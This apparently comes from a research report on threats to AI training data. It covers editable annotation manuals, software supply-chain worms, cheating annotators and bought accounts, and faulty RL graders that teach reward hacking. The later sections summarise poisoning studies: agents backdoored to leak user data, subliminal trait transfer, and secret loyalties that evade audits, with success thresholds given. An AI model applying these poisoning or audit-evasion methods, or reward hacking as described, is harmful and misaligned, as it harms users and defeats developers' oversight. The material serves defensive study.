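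Anyone with the link could also edit some of the documents. For the safety of the models, this is more serious than a competitor reading them, because someone who edits a manual could change what every worker on the project does. Reading a manual reveals something about Google's plans but doesn't change its model.

Suppose 300 people each rate 40 answers a day, and a stranger adds a line to their manual telling them to prefer answers that never express doubt. The project would then produce up to 12,000 distorted ratings a day, compared with 40 if the stranger bribed one worker. The stranger wouldn't need to hack anything, write training examples or get past a filter.

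The usual quality checks could miss the change to the manual. Comparing two workers' answers to the same item wouldn't reveal it, because honest workers who follow the same altered manual will agree. A reviewer who uses that manual will mark both answers correct. The lab would be more likely to notice the change if it checked the work against its own copy of the instructions.

If a list of workers can be edited, someone labelled as a cheat could remove the label, or apply it to a careful worker to get them removed. Data vendors already have trouble with spam and the sale of worker accounts, and an open list would make both harder to control.

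There are no reports of anyone maliciously changing a document, and Ticong doesn't say how many of the customers' manuals were editable. Google Docs normally keeps a history of edits, so Scale AI could have checked for such changes. The company said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing its documents publicly. It has not been established whether any outsider besides the reporters opened the files.

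### Software that runs as soon as someone installs or opens it

The false "torchtriton" package described earlier was a simpler predecessor of the attack on LiteLLM. In December 2022, an attacker used it to steal files from users of the training library PyTorch, whose maintainers warned users at the end of the month. The attacker changed what people installed, but there is no record of a change to anyone's training data or model.

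PyPI says most malicious uploads are still new packages, often with names that resemble popular ones. In the LiteLLM attack, the attackers instead put their code into a package people already used and trusted. They could then use passwords stolen from its users to take over more packages and repeat the process.

By June 2026 attackers had automated this cycle. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes Miasma, a worm (a self-spreading program) that reached Microsoft's projects on GitHub. On 5 June, GitHub's automatic defences disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds. The disabled repositories included "llm-fine-tuning" and a widely copied example of how to connect a company's documents to an OpenAI model.

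Developers could be infected without installing anything, just by opening a project in a coding tool such as Claude Code, Gemini CLI or VS Code, because these tools can run set-up commands that they find in a project's files. For Cursor, another coding tool, the attackers wrote an instruction asking the AI agent to run the malicious file as part of the set-up, which the agent would treat as an ordinary request. Miasma then stole the developer's credentials, looked for other projects the developer could edit, and added itself to those.

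This is a particular danger for AI developers, because their engineers rely heavily on these tools and may use them on machines that can reach training code. But NSFOCUS describes the theft of credentials, not changes to a model or its data. It details the malicious files in only one of the 73 repositories, and GitHub may have disabled some of the others as a precaution.

NSFOCUS names TeamPCP as the worm's operator. This attribution is less certain than the one for Trivy, because an earlier version of the worm had been public since May and others could have adapted it.

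Incomplete replacement of stolen credentials was a weakness in both the Trivy attack and Miasma. The Trivy team failed to replace them all on 1 March, which gave the attackers another chance 18 days later. At Microsoft, attackers used a contributor's account to tamper with a package on 19 May and got back in through the same account 17 days later. Either nobody had replaced the account's credentials or the worm had stolen the new ones. Miasma also made cleaning up risky, because it left a decoy token on infected machines and deleted the owner's files if someone cancelled the token.

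The other weakness is in provenance records. When the attackers replaced old versions of Trivy's companion tool, they copied the author, date and description from each original. A close look would have exposed the forgery, since some changes were dated 2021 but built on code from March 2026. The forged changes also lacked the originals' digital signatures.

In an earlier wave of the Miasma attacks, on 1 June, attackers took over the publishing system for a group of packages from the software company Red Hat and released malicious versions with valid signatures. A signed record can show which system built a package, but not who was controlling that system at the time. The same limit would apply to signed training data from a vendor whose systems an attacker had entered.

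### Model files that contain code

Developers also download finished models, for example to filter web pages or grade answers. Depending on the format, a model file can contain more than numbers.

An older Python format called pickle stores instructions for rebuilding an object in memory, and those instructions can include function calls. An attacker can add a call that runs a command as soon as someone loads the file, and leave the rest unchanged so that the model works normally. The command has the same access as the person who loaded the file, who may have no reason to suspect anything.

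Attackers have tried to reach AI developers through shared model files. In *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), Haryati and Zychlinski cite a 2024 investigation by their employer, the security company JFrog, which found malicious pickle files on public model-sharing sites. The number of uploads is a poor measure of harm, because a file that nobody loads does nothing and some suspicious files are researchers' demonstrations. There is no recorded case of such a file altering a leading developer's model or training data.

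Hugging Face responded to the danger with a format called safetensors, which stores the weights purely as data, so loading a file doesn't run instructions from it. This fixes the problem for people who refuse files in the older format, but doesn't protect them from separate program files that come with a model.

It also can't show whether the weights themselves are safe. In a laboratory test, Haryati and Zychlinski trained a small open model to leak a secret when it had access to certain tools, but the model behaved normally in ordinary chat. An attacker could share such a model in safetensors files, and a scanner looking for hidden code would find none, because the harmful behaviour is in the weights.

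Even without those tools, a borrowed model can pose another risk when a developer uses it in training. If a lab used one to grade answers and someone had trained it to favour a certain kind of answer, its scores would pass that preference on to the lab's own model. The attacker wouldn't need to steal a password or enter the lab's systems, and safetensors wouldn't prevent this.

### Theft and alteration in each case

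| Case | What was taken | Was training data or a model altered? | How it was found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy, 2026 | Passwords and keys from projects that ran it | None on record; the attackers altered the software | The Trivy team detected it |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | Passwords and keys from people who installed it | None on record; the attackers altered the packages but not the source code | Users reported it to PyPI |
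| Mercor, 2026 | Workers' personal information and some customer information; the total is disputed | None on record; Mercor's public statements don't address it | Mercor credits its own security team |
| Scale AI, 2025 | No known theft, but outsiders could read the files | None on record; outsiders could edit some files | Business Insider's reporters found the files |
| PyTorch, 2022 | User names, settings and personal files | None on record; the attacker supplied a false component | PyTorch's maintainers announced it; who noticed first is unclear |
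| Miasma at Microsoft, 2026 | Developers' passwords and keys | None on record; the attackers altered project files | GitHub's automatic defences reacted |
| Malicious model files | No confirmed loss at a leading developer | None on record at a leading developer; the uploaded files were themselves malicious | JFrog's researchers found examples |

The attackers who altered software did so to steal credentials. They may often have had enough access to change training files too, but seem to have had no financial reason to.

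A state or another patient attacker could use the same route to change a few hundred training examples, or one line in a manual, and would be much harder to notice. Such an attacker would not need to send stolen data to an outside server, as the malicious code had to in several of these cases, or advertise what they had taken, as Lapsus$ did.

Finding such a change requires comparing the current copy with a trusted earlier one. Mercor's customers could do this for any work that was on its systems between 24 and 30 March. Mercor says it has given each customer findings about their own data, so some may already know whether their data was changed.

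## Do pay and deadlines spoil training data without any attacker?

The break-in at Mercor and the open manuals at Scale AI gave outsiders a chance to tamper with purchased data. A vendor's own workers can also spoil the data if they earn more by doing the job poorly. Buying human-made data ranked near the bottom for scrutiny, so poor work there is more likely to go unnoticed.

### When only part of a job is measured

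In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom consider a worker who divides effort between two parts of a job. The employer can count one part, such as finished answers, but can't observe the other, such as the care behind them. Suppose the worker receives a fixed wage plus a bonus for each counted unit, and finds both parts equally tiring. Moving an hour from care to output is then no more tiring and earns a bonus, so a worker interested only in money will move every hour, however small the bonus.

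If careless answers are worthless, the employer in this model does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus and rely on whatever effort the worker makes anyway. This no longer holds if the worker would then do nothing, or if the employer can measure care cheaply.

Most vendors try to measure how careful workers are by checking a sample of their work. Suppose a vendor pays $5 per written answer and checks one answer in 20. A careful answer takes 20 minutes and always passes, while one pasted from a chatbot takes five minutes. The table shows the worker's hourly earnings under two penalties. The second penalty is a ban, which the worker gets around by buying a new account for $70. That price comes from an offer described below, and the other numbers are invented.

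| Penalty for a failed check | Careful work | Pasting, if checkers always recognise it | Pasting, if they recognise it half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay for that answer | $15 | $57 | $58.50 |
| A ban | $15 | $15 | $37.50 |

Refusing to pay for bad answers does little to deter workers, because it costs them at most 25 cents per answer on average. A ban removes the advantage of pasting, but only if checkers recognise every pasted answer they see. Checking one answer in five would help more, because workers who pasted answers and bought new accounts to replace banned ones would then lose money, even if checkers missed half the pasted answers.

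Some vendors pay by the hour instead, but their time limits still give workers a reason to rush. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, based on more than 50 interviews, describes the rules at Outlier, a company owned by Scale AI. Workers who need extra time on a task get a lower rate, and on some projects they get nothing if they still don't finish. One American teacher spent two hours reworking a document and fixed one of two problems that the system had flagged, but couldn't find the other before time ran out and faced no pay. A worker in that position earns more by submitting anything the system will accept than by getting the answer right.

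*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a Guardian interview with a woman who rated answers from Google's Gemini for the contractor GlobalLogic. About six months after she started, her time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15, and in that time she had to read, fact-check and rate around 500 words. In a survey by the American union CWA, over half of the data workers who received time estimates said these were often too short for accurate work, and 87% of respondents regularly got tasks they weren't trained for. A union has an interest in reporting bad conditions, but these complaints match what workers told reporters.

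### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

The best-documented case of paid workers producing bad training data comes from Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" programme, which was meant to supply specialists to train Google's AI. *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* (Landymore) summarises an investigation by the magazine Inc., which obtained internal documents and spoke to former contractors. According to the documents, workers submitted large amounts of gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT-style models between March 2023 and April 2024.

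According to the former contractors, many of these workers still got paid because there were too few staff to catch them. Some who were caught came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location. A former manager who reviewed and approved work said that customers asked for people with particular degrees, but nobody verified the degrees. The manager recalled that the company once sent 800 spammers to a single team.

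Scale AI told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies. It said the documents showed it had safeguards to "detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers".

Both accounts could be largely true, because the contractors described what workers submitted and got paid for, while the company described what it delivered. Nobody has published the share of spam that reached Google, so blaming spam for any fault in Google's models has no sound basis. But paying for spam encourages more of it, even if the vendor deletes every bad answer before delivery.

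The safeguards that Landymore describes were also weak. Supervisors were told to run answers through ZeroGPT, which is meant to detect machine-written text, but no tool does this reliably. Staff were also told in other memos to turn away workers from countries including Kenya, Egypt, Pakistan and Venezuela. This punished honest workers there and probably made accounts from permitted countries more valuable.

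### The trade in annotator accounts

Business Insider's *AI training is booming* found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to these data vendor accounts, both real and fake. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters pointed them out.

Reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* posed as buyers and sellers of accounts. Some sellers are residents of rich countries who pass the identity check and then rent out the account for a share of the pay. Others are middlemen. One man with a Kenyan phone number asked a reporter for a Spanish phone number and identity document to open an account, and said he obtained ten accounts a day this way. The buyers are mostly workers in countries where the same job pays much less. One buyer said the Canadian owner of an account let him keep 50% of its earnings.

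The arrangement works because vendors check identity mainly when someone opens an account. The name, document and tax details are real, but they belong to someone else. The worker connects through a "residential proxy", which makes the traffic appear to come from a home in the right country. Any degree or test score attached to the account is also no evidence of the current user's qualifications.

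People who buy accounts don't always do bad work. The man with the Canadian account said that poor work gets accounts suspended, so he has a reason to be careful. Some advertised accounts may not exist, so the number of advertisements is a poor guide to how many accounts buyers actually receive. A reporter paid $70 for one and another $30 for a supposed extra, and the seller then demanded $50 more without handing anything over.

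Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it looks for suspicious behaviour. It does catch some people. A man who said he ran a team of workers complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

If one team can hold 40 accounts, it can also defeat a common quality check, in which two workers answer the same item and the vendor compares their answers. In a project with 300 accounts, the team would supply both workers on about one item in 57, or about 174 items in 10,000. A lazy team could use this to hide pasted answers, and a hostile one could use it to make planted answers look confirmed.

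A hostile buyer would face some obstacles. Vendors give projects code names such as "Cabbage Patch", and most workers don't know which company they are working for. Workers also can't count on getting tasks, since many wait days for work. To poison a particular lab's model, the buyer would need many accounts, some luck or a friend inside the vendor. Stealing instructions would be easier, because one account on the right project would be enough.

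No public report identifies anyone who bought an annotator account to sabotage a model. The closest known case is North Korea's programme of placing IT workers in foreign companies under false identities. Heiner, an investigator at the Security Alliance, says these workers recruit people abroad to lend them identities and accounts on freelance sites, the same service that account sellers offer. Fortune reports that the workers take freelance and subcontracted work as well as ordinary jobs. The security company Okta tracked one applicant through hundreds of interviews and found that the applicant strongly favoured AI-related roles.

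These workers are mostly after wages, and some steal data or extort their employers. Nothing in these reports suggests that they alter training data. But a state already has the people, false identities and patience that such an attack would need. The workers would also pass tests designed to catch careless work. In Axios' *How North Korea's IT army is hacking the global job market* (2025), a Google security executive recalls telling an employer about a suspected infiltrator and hearing that the man was the company's best worker.

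### How often paid workers use AI

In 2023 Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 30–40% of crowd workers (people who do small online tasks for pay) relied on language models to produce text. That estimate dates from the early months of chatbots, and newer evidence is limited. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites it alongside a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific admitted using models to answer open-ended questions.

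Velutharambath and colleagues ran their own survey from August 2025 to March 2026. Of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 said they had seen machine-written ones. The 44% is the share of researchers who noticed the problem, so it can't be compared with the estimates for workers. It probably understates how many studies were affected, since the figure rose to 60% among researchers with over five years' experience, who may be better at spotting machine-written answers.

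Most of those signs are weak. Researchers most often mentioned an AI-like style and suspiciously fast answers, while only nine said that workers had told them. Nine of the 155 respondents also admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

None of these figures comes from a vendor that supplies a leading lab. Such vendors recruit more specialists and pay many of them better, which should reduce cheating. But a specialist can also save more time by letting a model write a long answer. Models have also improved a great deal since 2023, so an answer pasted from one is now harder to recognise and more likely to be correct.

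An answer pasted from a chatbot can be correct and still not be worth what the lab paid for it. Labs generate plenty of machine-written data on purpose, and they know which model wrote it. When a worker secretly uses a model, the lab pays for a person's judgement, gets a model's, and records the wrong source. Velutharambath and colleagues also note that machine-written answers resemble each other more than people's do. If hundreds of raters ask the same chatbot which answer is better, the lab collects that chatbot's preference hundreds of times instead of the preferences of hundreds of people.

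### Practice tasks with faulty graders

Labs increasingly buy practice tasks for reinforcement learning, each with its own grader. For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain got information from 18 people at task vendors and AI labs. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, and contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. A lab pays about four or five times as much for a task that the vendor won't sell to anyone else.

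Shared tasks are therefore much cheaper, but one faulty grader can affect several companies' models. A lab that compared its model with a rival's might not notice the fault, because both models would have it.

The multitask problem is purer here than with annotators, because some annotators do careful work out of pride, while training reinforces only what the grader scores. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W, who worked on reinforcement learning for Gemini, describes a customer-service task that rewards changing a ticket from "open" to "resolved", so the model learns to click "resolve" while the customer still has the problem. In another example, a simulated sales system returns old data when it is busy. The model makes a sensible choice based on that data, receives a low score and learns to avoid the correct procedure.

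Several audits in 2026 measured how common such faults are. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined software bug fixes that had passed a task's tests and then been used to train an open coding agent. Rajan ran 873 of them beside the correct fix. In 19.4% of cases the two behaved differently on something the task described, but many of the differences were harmless. A model reviewing them judged 6.9% of the 873 fixes to be wrong, and other reviews gave figures between 6.4% and 10.5%. No person checked these judgements. One wrong fix checked for the random numbers used in the tests and looked up the expected answers in a table.

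*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told three leading models to pass tasks without doing the work. *Veritas* (2026) describes tests of the graders. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers SWE-Bench Pro, a set of coding tasks. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, Scale AI released that set.

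| Audit | What it looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rajan, first training set | Wrong fixes that the tests had accepted | 6.9% of 873 |
| Rajan, second training set | The same | 5.4% of 485 |
| *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* | Tasks that a model can pass by cheating | 22% of 1,860 |
| *Veritas*, Agents' Last Exam | Graders that accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one | 27 of 82 |
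| *Veritas*, DeepSWE | Graders that give full marks when part of the fix is missing | 36 of 106 |
| OpenAI, SWE-Bench Pro | Broken tasks of any kind | About 30% of 731 |

Rajan's two rows are the closest to real training because they count bad examples that a model learned from. The larger figures count tasks that could go wrong. Many of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro were tests that reject correct work, which wastes training but doesn't teach a model to cheat. All six rows cover public sets, most of which were built to test models. Nobody has published an error rate for tasks that a vendor sold privately to a leading lab.

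The effect of grading errors on training depends on whether they are random or consistent. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) summarises a mathematical result showing that a grader with random errors still reinforces the right behaviour if it passes correct answers more often than wrong ones. For example, if it passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, correct answers still get more reward on average. But if a trick passes every time, it gets more reward than correct answers do, and training will favour it once the model finds it.

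Experiments differ on how much this matters. The same paper cites one in which making half the graders too lenient lowered the model's real ability by 7 points. Rajan cites another, on short Python problems, in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.2 points. The effect may have been smaller in the second because the model found fewer tricks, but the summaries don't show whether that is the reason.

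### Would a lab notice?

Labs have their own reasons to accept imperfect data. They want it quickly, and Barber and Denain's interviewees said the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while producing more tasks. One asked how a company could make sure its contractors weren't just using language models.

Secrecy adds to the difficulty, because vendors often don't know whether a lab uses their tasks for reinforcement learning or fine-tunes a model on the successful attempts. A vendor that never sees the resulting model can't tell which of its tasks did harm, so it learns mainly what the buyer will accept. Barber and Denain report that labs are making more of the tasks themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. That removes the vendor's bad incentives, but the people who make the tasks then work for the same company as the people who check them.

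It is less clear that labs depend on too few vendors. The Nation (2025) reported an estimate that Google may use up to 12,000 AI workers through seven to ten contractors. Google also left Scale AI after Meta bought 49% of it. The vendors may depend on a few labs more than the labs depend on them. If so, labs can demand better work, provided they can recognise it.

The case that pay and deadlines can spoil training data starts with money. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) estimates what a lab spends on computing for each practice task. If a model makes 64 attempts at 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, one training run costs $480 per task. Five runs cost $2,400, so saving a few hundred dollars on a worse task makes little sense. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu sell expensive tasks and so have an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning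 doesn't depend on who makes it. Computing has become cheaper since, which weakens the argument somewhat unless attempts have also become longer.

Researchers who train models also say they reject bad tasks. Auriel W describes having to throw away a vendor's work after it taught a model the wrong things. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a team that audited 147 training environments every one to three days, covering at least 10,000 attempts each time. The team looked for signs that the model had tried to read the grader's files and for large groups of identical scores, which suggest that one fixed answer always passes. It also reconstructed the three best attempts in each environment to see what the model had really done.

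This is good evidence that a careful lab would quickly notice gibberish or a broken simulator. Faults that raise the score are harder to catch because they look like progress. That team examined its highest-scoring attempts for this reason, but it isn't known how many other labs do the same.

A model can also look fine despite bad examples in its training data. The coding agent trained on Rajan's first set, which included wrong fixes, solved 40.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test. It might have done better without them, but the score alone gave its developers no reason to check the data. The test has similar weaknesses. Rajan found that 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks accepted a fix that behaved differently from the correct one.

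## What can tampered fine-tuning data do to a finished model?

A worker who pastes in chatbot answers to save time makes a model a little worse. A hostile worker or vendor could use the same access to plant a particular behaviour in the model. In one experiment, a hundred poisoned examples were enough to do this.

### Why a supplier has more influence than a website

Graf and colleagues found that filters stop most of the text that people plant on the web. A vendor sends its examples straight to the lab, which trains on them unless a filter or spot check catches a problem.

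The supplier of fine-tuning data also chooses exactly what the model practises, in the format that the finished product uses. An attacker who plants web text controls this less directly, and Hu and colleagues' pretraining backdoor showed up much less before fine-tuning had taught the model that format. Fine-tuning also comes late, so less training follows to weaken the effect.

Fine-tuning datasets are also smaller than pretraining datasets, so each example makes up a larger share of the data. This probably matters less, since the success of Souly and colleagues' attacks depended more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share.

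Few people can get into this position. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish four kinds of access: adding examples to the training data, editing the weights, publishing an adapter for others to download, and uploading data to a company's fine-tuning service. Most studies assume the first. To add examples to a leading lab's private data, an attacker would have to work for the lab or a vendor, buy a worker's account, or break in. Anyone can pay for a fine-tuning service, but it normally changes only the customer's own copy of the model.

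### Teaching an agent to leak data

Developers train agents on traces, which record what an agent saw at each step and what it did next. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, poisoned traces so that an agent would send a user's private information to an attacker's server whenever a trigger appeared. They tested three routes:

- The attacker poses as a data provider and supplies traces in which the trigger leads to the leak.
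- The attacker publishes a model that already has the backdoor, and a developer fine-tunes it on clean data.
- The attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output. A strong "teacher" model that is collecting traces for the developer obeys them, and its mistake becomes training data for a smaller model.

The last route, which Boisvert and colleagues call environment poisoning, is an exception to the rule about access because the attacker never touches the dataset. But the attack works only if the teacher visits the attacker's page, follows the instructions and produces a trace that passes the developer's quality checks. In the web experiment, other models ran two such checks. The experiment didn't test whether a teacher would find the attacker's page, because the researchers put the instructions into pages the teacher was already visiting.

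The team used two sets of tasks. In one, an agent uses software tools to serve shop or airline customers, and in the other, it browses websites.

| Route | Tasks | Poison or clean-up | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying traces | Customer service | 40 poisoned examples | 0% |
| Supplying traces | Customer service | 80 poisoned examples | 1% |
| Supplying traces | Customer service | 100 poisoned examples, equal to 2.5% of the clean data | 97% |
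| Supplying traces | Web | 225 poisoned examples | Above zero |
| Supplying traces | Web | 454 poisoned examples, equal to 1% of the clean data | 99% |
| Publishing a model | Customer service | Up to 5,000 clean examples afterwards | Above 90% |
| Publishing a model | Web | Thousands of clean examples afterwards | 100% |
| Environment poisoning | Customer service | 200 poisoned examples | 100% |
| Environment poisoning | Web | 1,242 poisoned examples | 92% |

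In customer service, the attack's success rate jumped from 1% with 80 poisoned examples to 97% with 100. A filter that removed a quarter of the poisoned examples would therefore probably stop an attacker who supplied 100, but make little difference to one who supplied 200. An attacker who doesn't know the threshold has good reason to supply extra examples.

For comparison, 2,500 short documents in Hu and colleagues' pretraining data almost never caused a model to output the planted command. The gap is large, but it isn't a clean measure of how much stronger fine-tuning data is, because the models and the length of the examples also differed.

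The poisoned agents completed about as many tasks as clean ones, so an ordinary performance test would not have revealed the backdoor. Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned examples, the attack worked 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and over 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. As in Hu and colleagues' experiments, a trigger made of meaningful text was much easier to learn than a random string. On the web tasks, at a 5% poisoning rate, the attack worked 98% of the time with meaningful text and 8% of the time with a random string.

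Two of these results are weaker than they look. The backdoored models had trained on data that was 25% or 50% poison, far more than the attack needed, so their backdoors may have been unusually hard to remove. The environment-poisoning tests used the hidden instructions themselves as the trigger, and some agents obey such instructions without any poisoned training. Boisvert and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, the smaller models obeyed 17% of the time in customer service and 41% on the web. But the web agent completed fewer than 1% of its tasks before fine-tuning, and clean training might also have made it better at following instructions, including the attacker's, so poison may not explain the whole rise to 92%.

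#### How the defences did

Boisvert and colleagues first ran the supplied traces through four guardrail models, which developers use to flag unsafe text. The best one caught under 8% of the poisoned examples. It also flagged 9% of harmless web examples and 52% of harmless customer-service examples, the latter mostly because they contained addresses and card numbers.

One guardrail, AprielGuard, did much better on environment poisoning in the web tasks. It caught 69% of the poisoned traces with no false alarms, probably because the attacker's instructions were still visible in them. Boisvert and colleagues argue that the roughly 370 traces it missed would be more than enough for the attack. This is uncertain, because in their tests 225 examples barely had an effect and the attack was known to be reliable at 454.

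Checking the agent's actions as they happened gave mixed results. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini caught every leak in the web tasks without a false alarm, but in customer service it caught none and flagged 89% of harmless actions. Sending customer data through a tool is a normal part of that job, so recognizing a leak requires understanding the task. A method that looks for unusual patterns inside the model caught every attack but also flagged at least 97% of harmless tasks.

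#### Coding agents

Attackers can use two of the same routes against agents that write software. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, where an attacker's commands run on somebody else's computer. Coding agents are a good target because they run commands as part of their work, and the machines they work on may hold the kinds of passwords and keys that the LiteLLM and Miasma attackers stole.

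An attacker with access to the weights may not need training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning an agent into a "sleeper" by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units of a network. Leading AI agents could spot the unusual edits. Someone who uploads models to a sharing site could use this attack, but a data vendor couldn't use it against a lab.

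### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Most of these attacks leave something a careful reader could find, even if the guardrails missed it, but subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, leaves nothing readable. A misaligned AI might pass a trait to its successor this way, through unrelated data. For example, a teacher model that prefers owls can pass that preference to a student model through lists of numbers.

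The teacher and student must share a base model, probably because two copies of the same model store a trait in the same weights. Training the student to reproduce the teacher's numbers then also moves those weights towards the trait. In a different model, the same weight changes would have some other effect.

A vendor therefore can't use just any model to write subliminal data for a lab. The easiest targets are companies that fine-tune public models, since the attacker can download the same base. For a lab that keeps its weights private, the obvious suspects are insiders and the lab's own AI agents. But the teacher doesn't always need special training. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) made a teacher just by instructing the ordinary model to answer in German. If a lab built its next assistant on the same base as its current one, a vendor might be able to write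 subliminal data by prompting the public chatbot. This remains a guess, because Clarke and colleagues used only open models.

#### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke and colleagues had the German-speaking teacher write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that mentioned a user called Michael. They kept only lists in the right format, so the data contained no German. A student trained on these lists never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on the combined data answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name.

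Longer training doesn't explain the change. When the team trained on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took, the student still never answered in German. With 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, it did so at most 4% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues propose that the student can't separate the name Michael from the number task in the poisoned data, because the two always appear together. On their account, the student links German to the task, which is more prominent, and nothing shows in ordinary conversation because nobody is asking for numbers. The clean lists show that the task doesn't go with German, so the student links German to the name instead.

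They put this into a simple formula for L, the share of the teacher's trait that the student shows when the trigger appears in conversation:

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues assume that c is much larger, because a name is a small part of the prompt, and use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding any number of unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

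The experiments mostly fit this pattern. The German disappeared when the team replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers, and also when they removed the names. But the formula can't explain why a second model, Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. In another test, the team trained models to give outdated bird names to Michael. With 600 such examples, the models wrote like someone from the 19th century in at most 10% of their answers to him. Adding 20,000 examples with current bird names raised that share to over 70%.

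The effect was weaker in a version where the poisoned examples showed harmful behaviour, in this case a model cheating on small tasks under an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. Some developers add instructions like this to training examples so that a model won't cheat without them. Trained on the poisoned examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the same instruction, up from 4.3% before training. When 80% of the examples were clean, the rate was 15.7%.

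This is a problem for a lab that tests each vendor's delivery separately. A trial model trained on one delivery might behave perfectly, and the backdoor might appear only after the lab mixed in similar work from other vendors. Labs often buy the same kind of task from several vendors, so their training mix could already include the contrasting data. The attacker would still need a trigger that was absent from the other vendors' data.

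It isn't clear how well the effect would carry over to a large lab's training. Clarke and colleagues used language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and nearly always trained small adapters. When they trained all of Gemma's weights instead, the backdoor appeared but usually disappeared as training continued.

Reading the examples doesn't guarantee that they are safe either. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

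### Models with a hidden loyalty

An attacker can easily specify a fixed command or a change of language in advance. Some researchers worry more about a "secret loyalty", in which a model quietly serves a particular person or organisation (the principal) and decides for itself how to do so. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which such models help their principal seize power.

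In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician in limited circumstances. When a user expressed extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the model was meant to encourage the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it was meant to behave like a normal assistant.

The training set had about 60,000 invented conversations. In some, the model acted for the politician it was meant to be loyal to. In others, it refused because the user's views didn't fit or because a different politician would benefit. Without the refusals, a 7-billion-parameter model also acted for the wrong politician in 19 of 100 test conversations, compared with none when they were included. Anyone screening the data would probably mistake these refusals for ordinary safety training.

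At all three model sizes, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations meant to trigger it. Lamerton and Roger then mixed ordinary chats into the training set to test whether dilution would weaken the loyalty in the 7-billion-parameter model. They also had a small Claude model rate 100 random conversations from each mixture for signs of danger, on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Poisoned share of the data | Loyalty appeared | Poisoned conversations among those rated 5 |
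|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 1 of 3 |

The differences in the middle column are small enough to be chance. But Lamerton and Roger lowered the poisoned share by adding clean chats while keeping the amount of poison the same, so these figures don't show that a little poison is enough. Each model trained on poisoned examples about 48,000 times. A simple backdoor, in which one odd sentence made the model declare its love for the politician, needed fewer than 900 examples. Flexible behaviour such as a secret loyalty seems to take far more data, so it would be harder for a single annotator to plant than for a vendor or an insider.

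#### Auditing the model or reading the data

Lamerton and Roger also tested whether an auditor could find the loyalty by talking to the finished model. They tried five methods, including asking directly and writing the start of an answer for the model to continue. None worked unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about. Even then, the best method succeeded 17% of the time, and on the diluted models no method exceeded about 3%.

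Petri, a tool in which one AI model questions another, did little better. When it was given both the politician's identity and the triggering views, it drew out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. But the smallest model produced similar answers 70% of the time before any loyalty training, so such an answer is weak evidence of that training on its own.

The audits failed partly because the loyalty was fragile. It appeared reliably in conversations like those in the training data and much less often in Petri's. Real users might not trigger it often either. An attacker with better data could probably make it appear more consistently, though an audit might then find it more easily.

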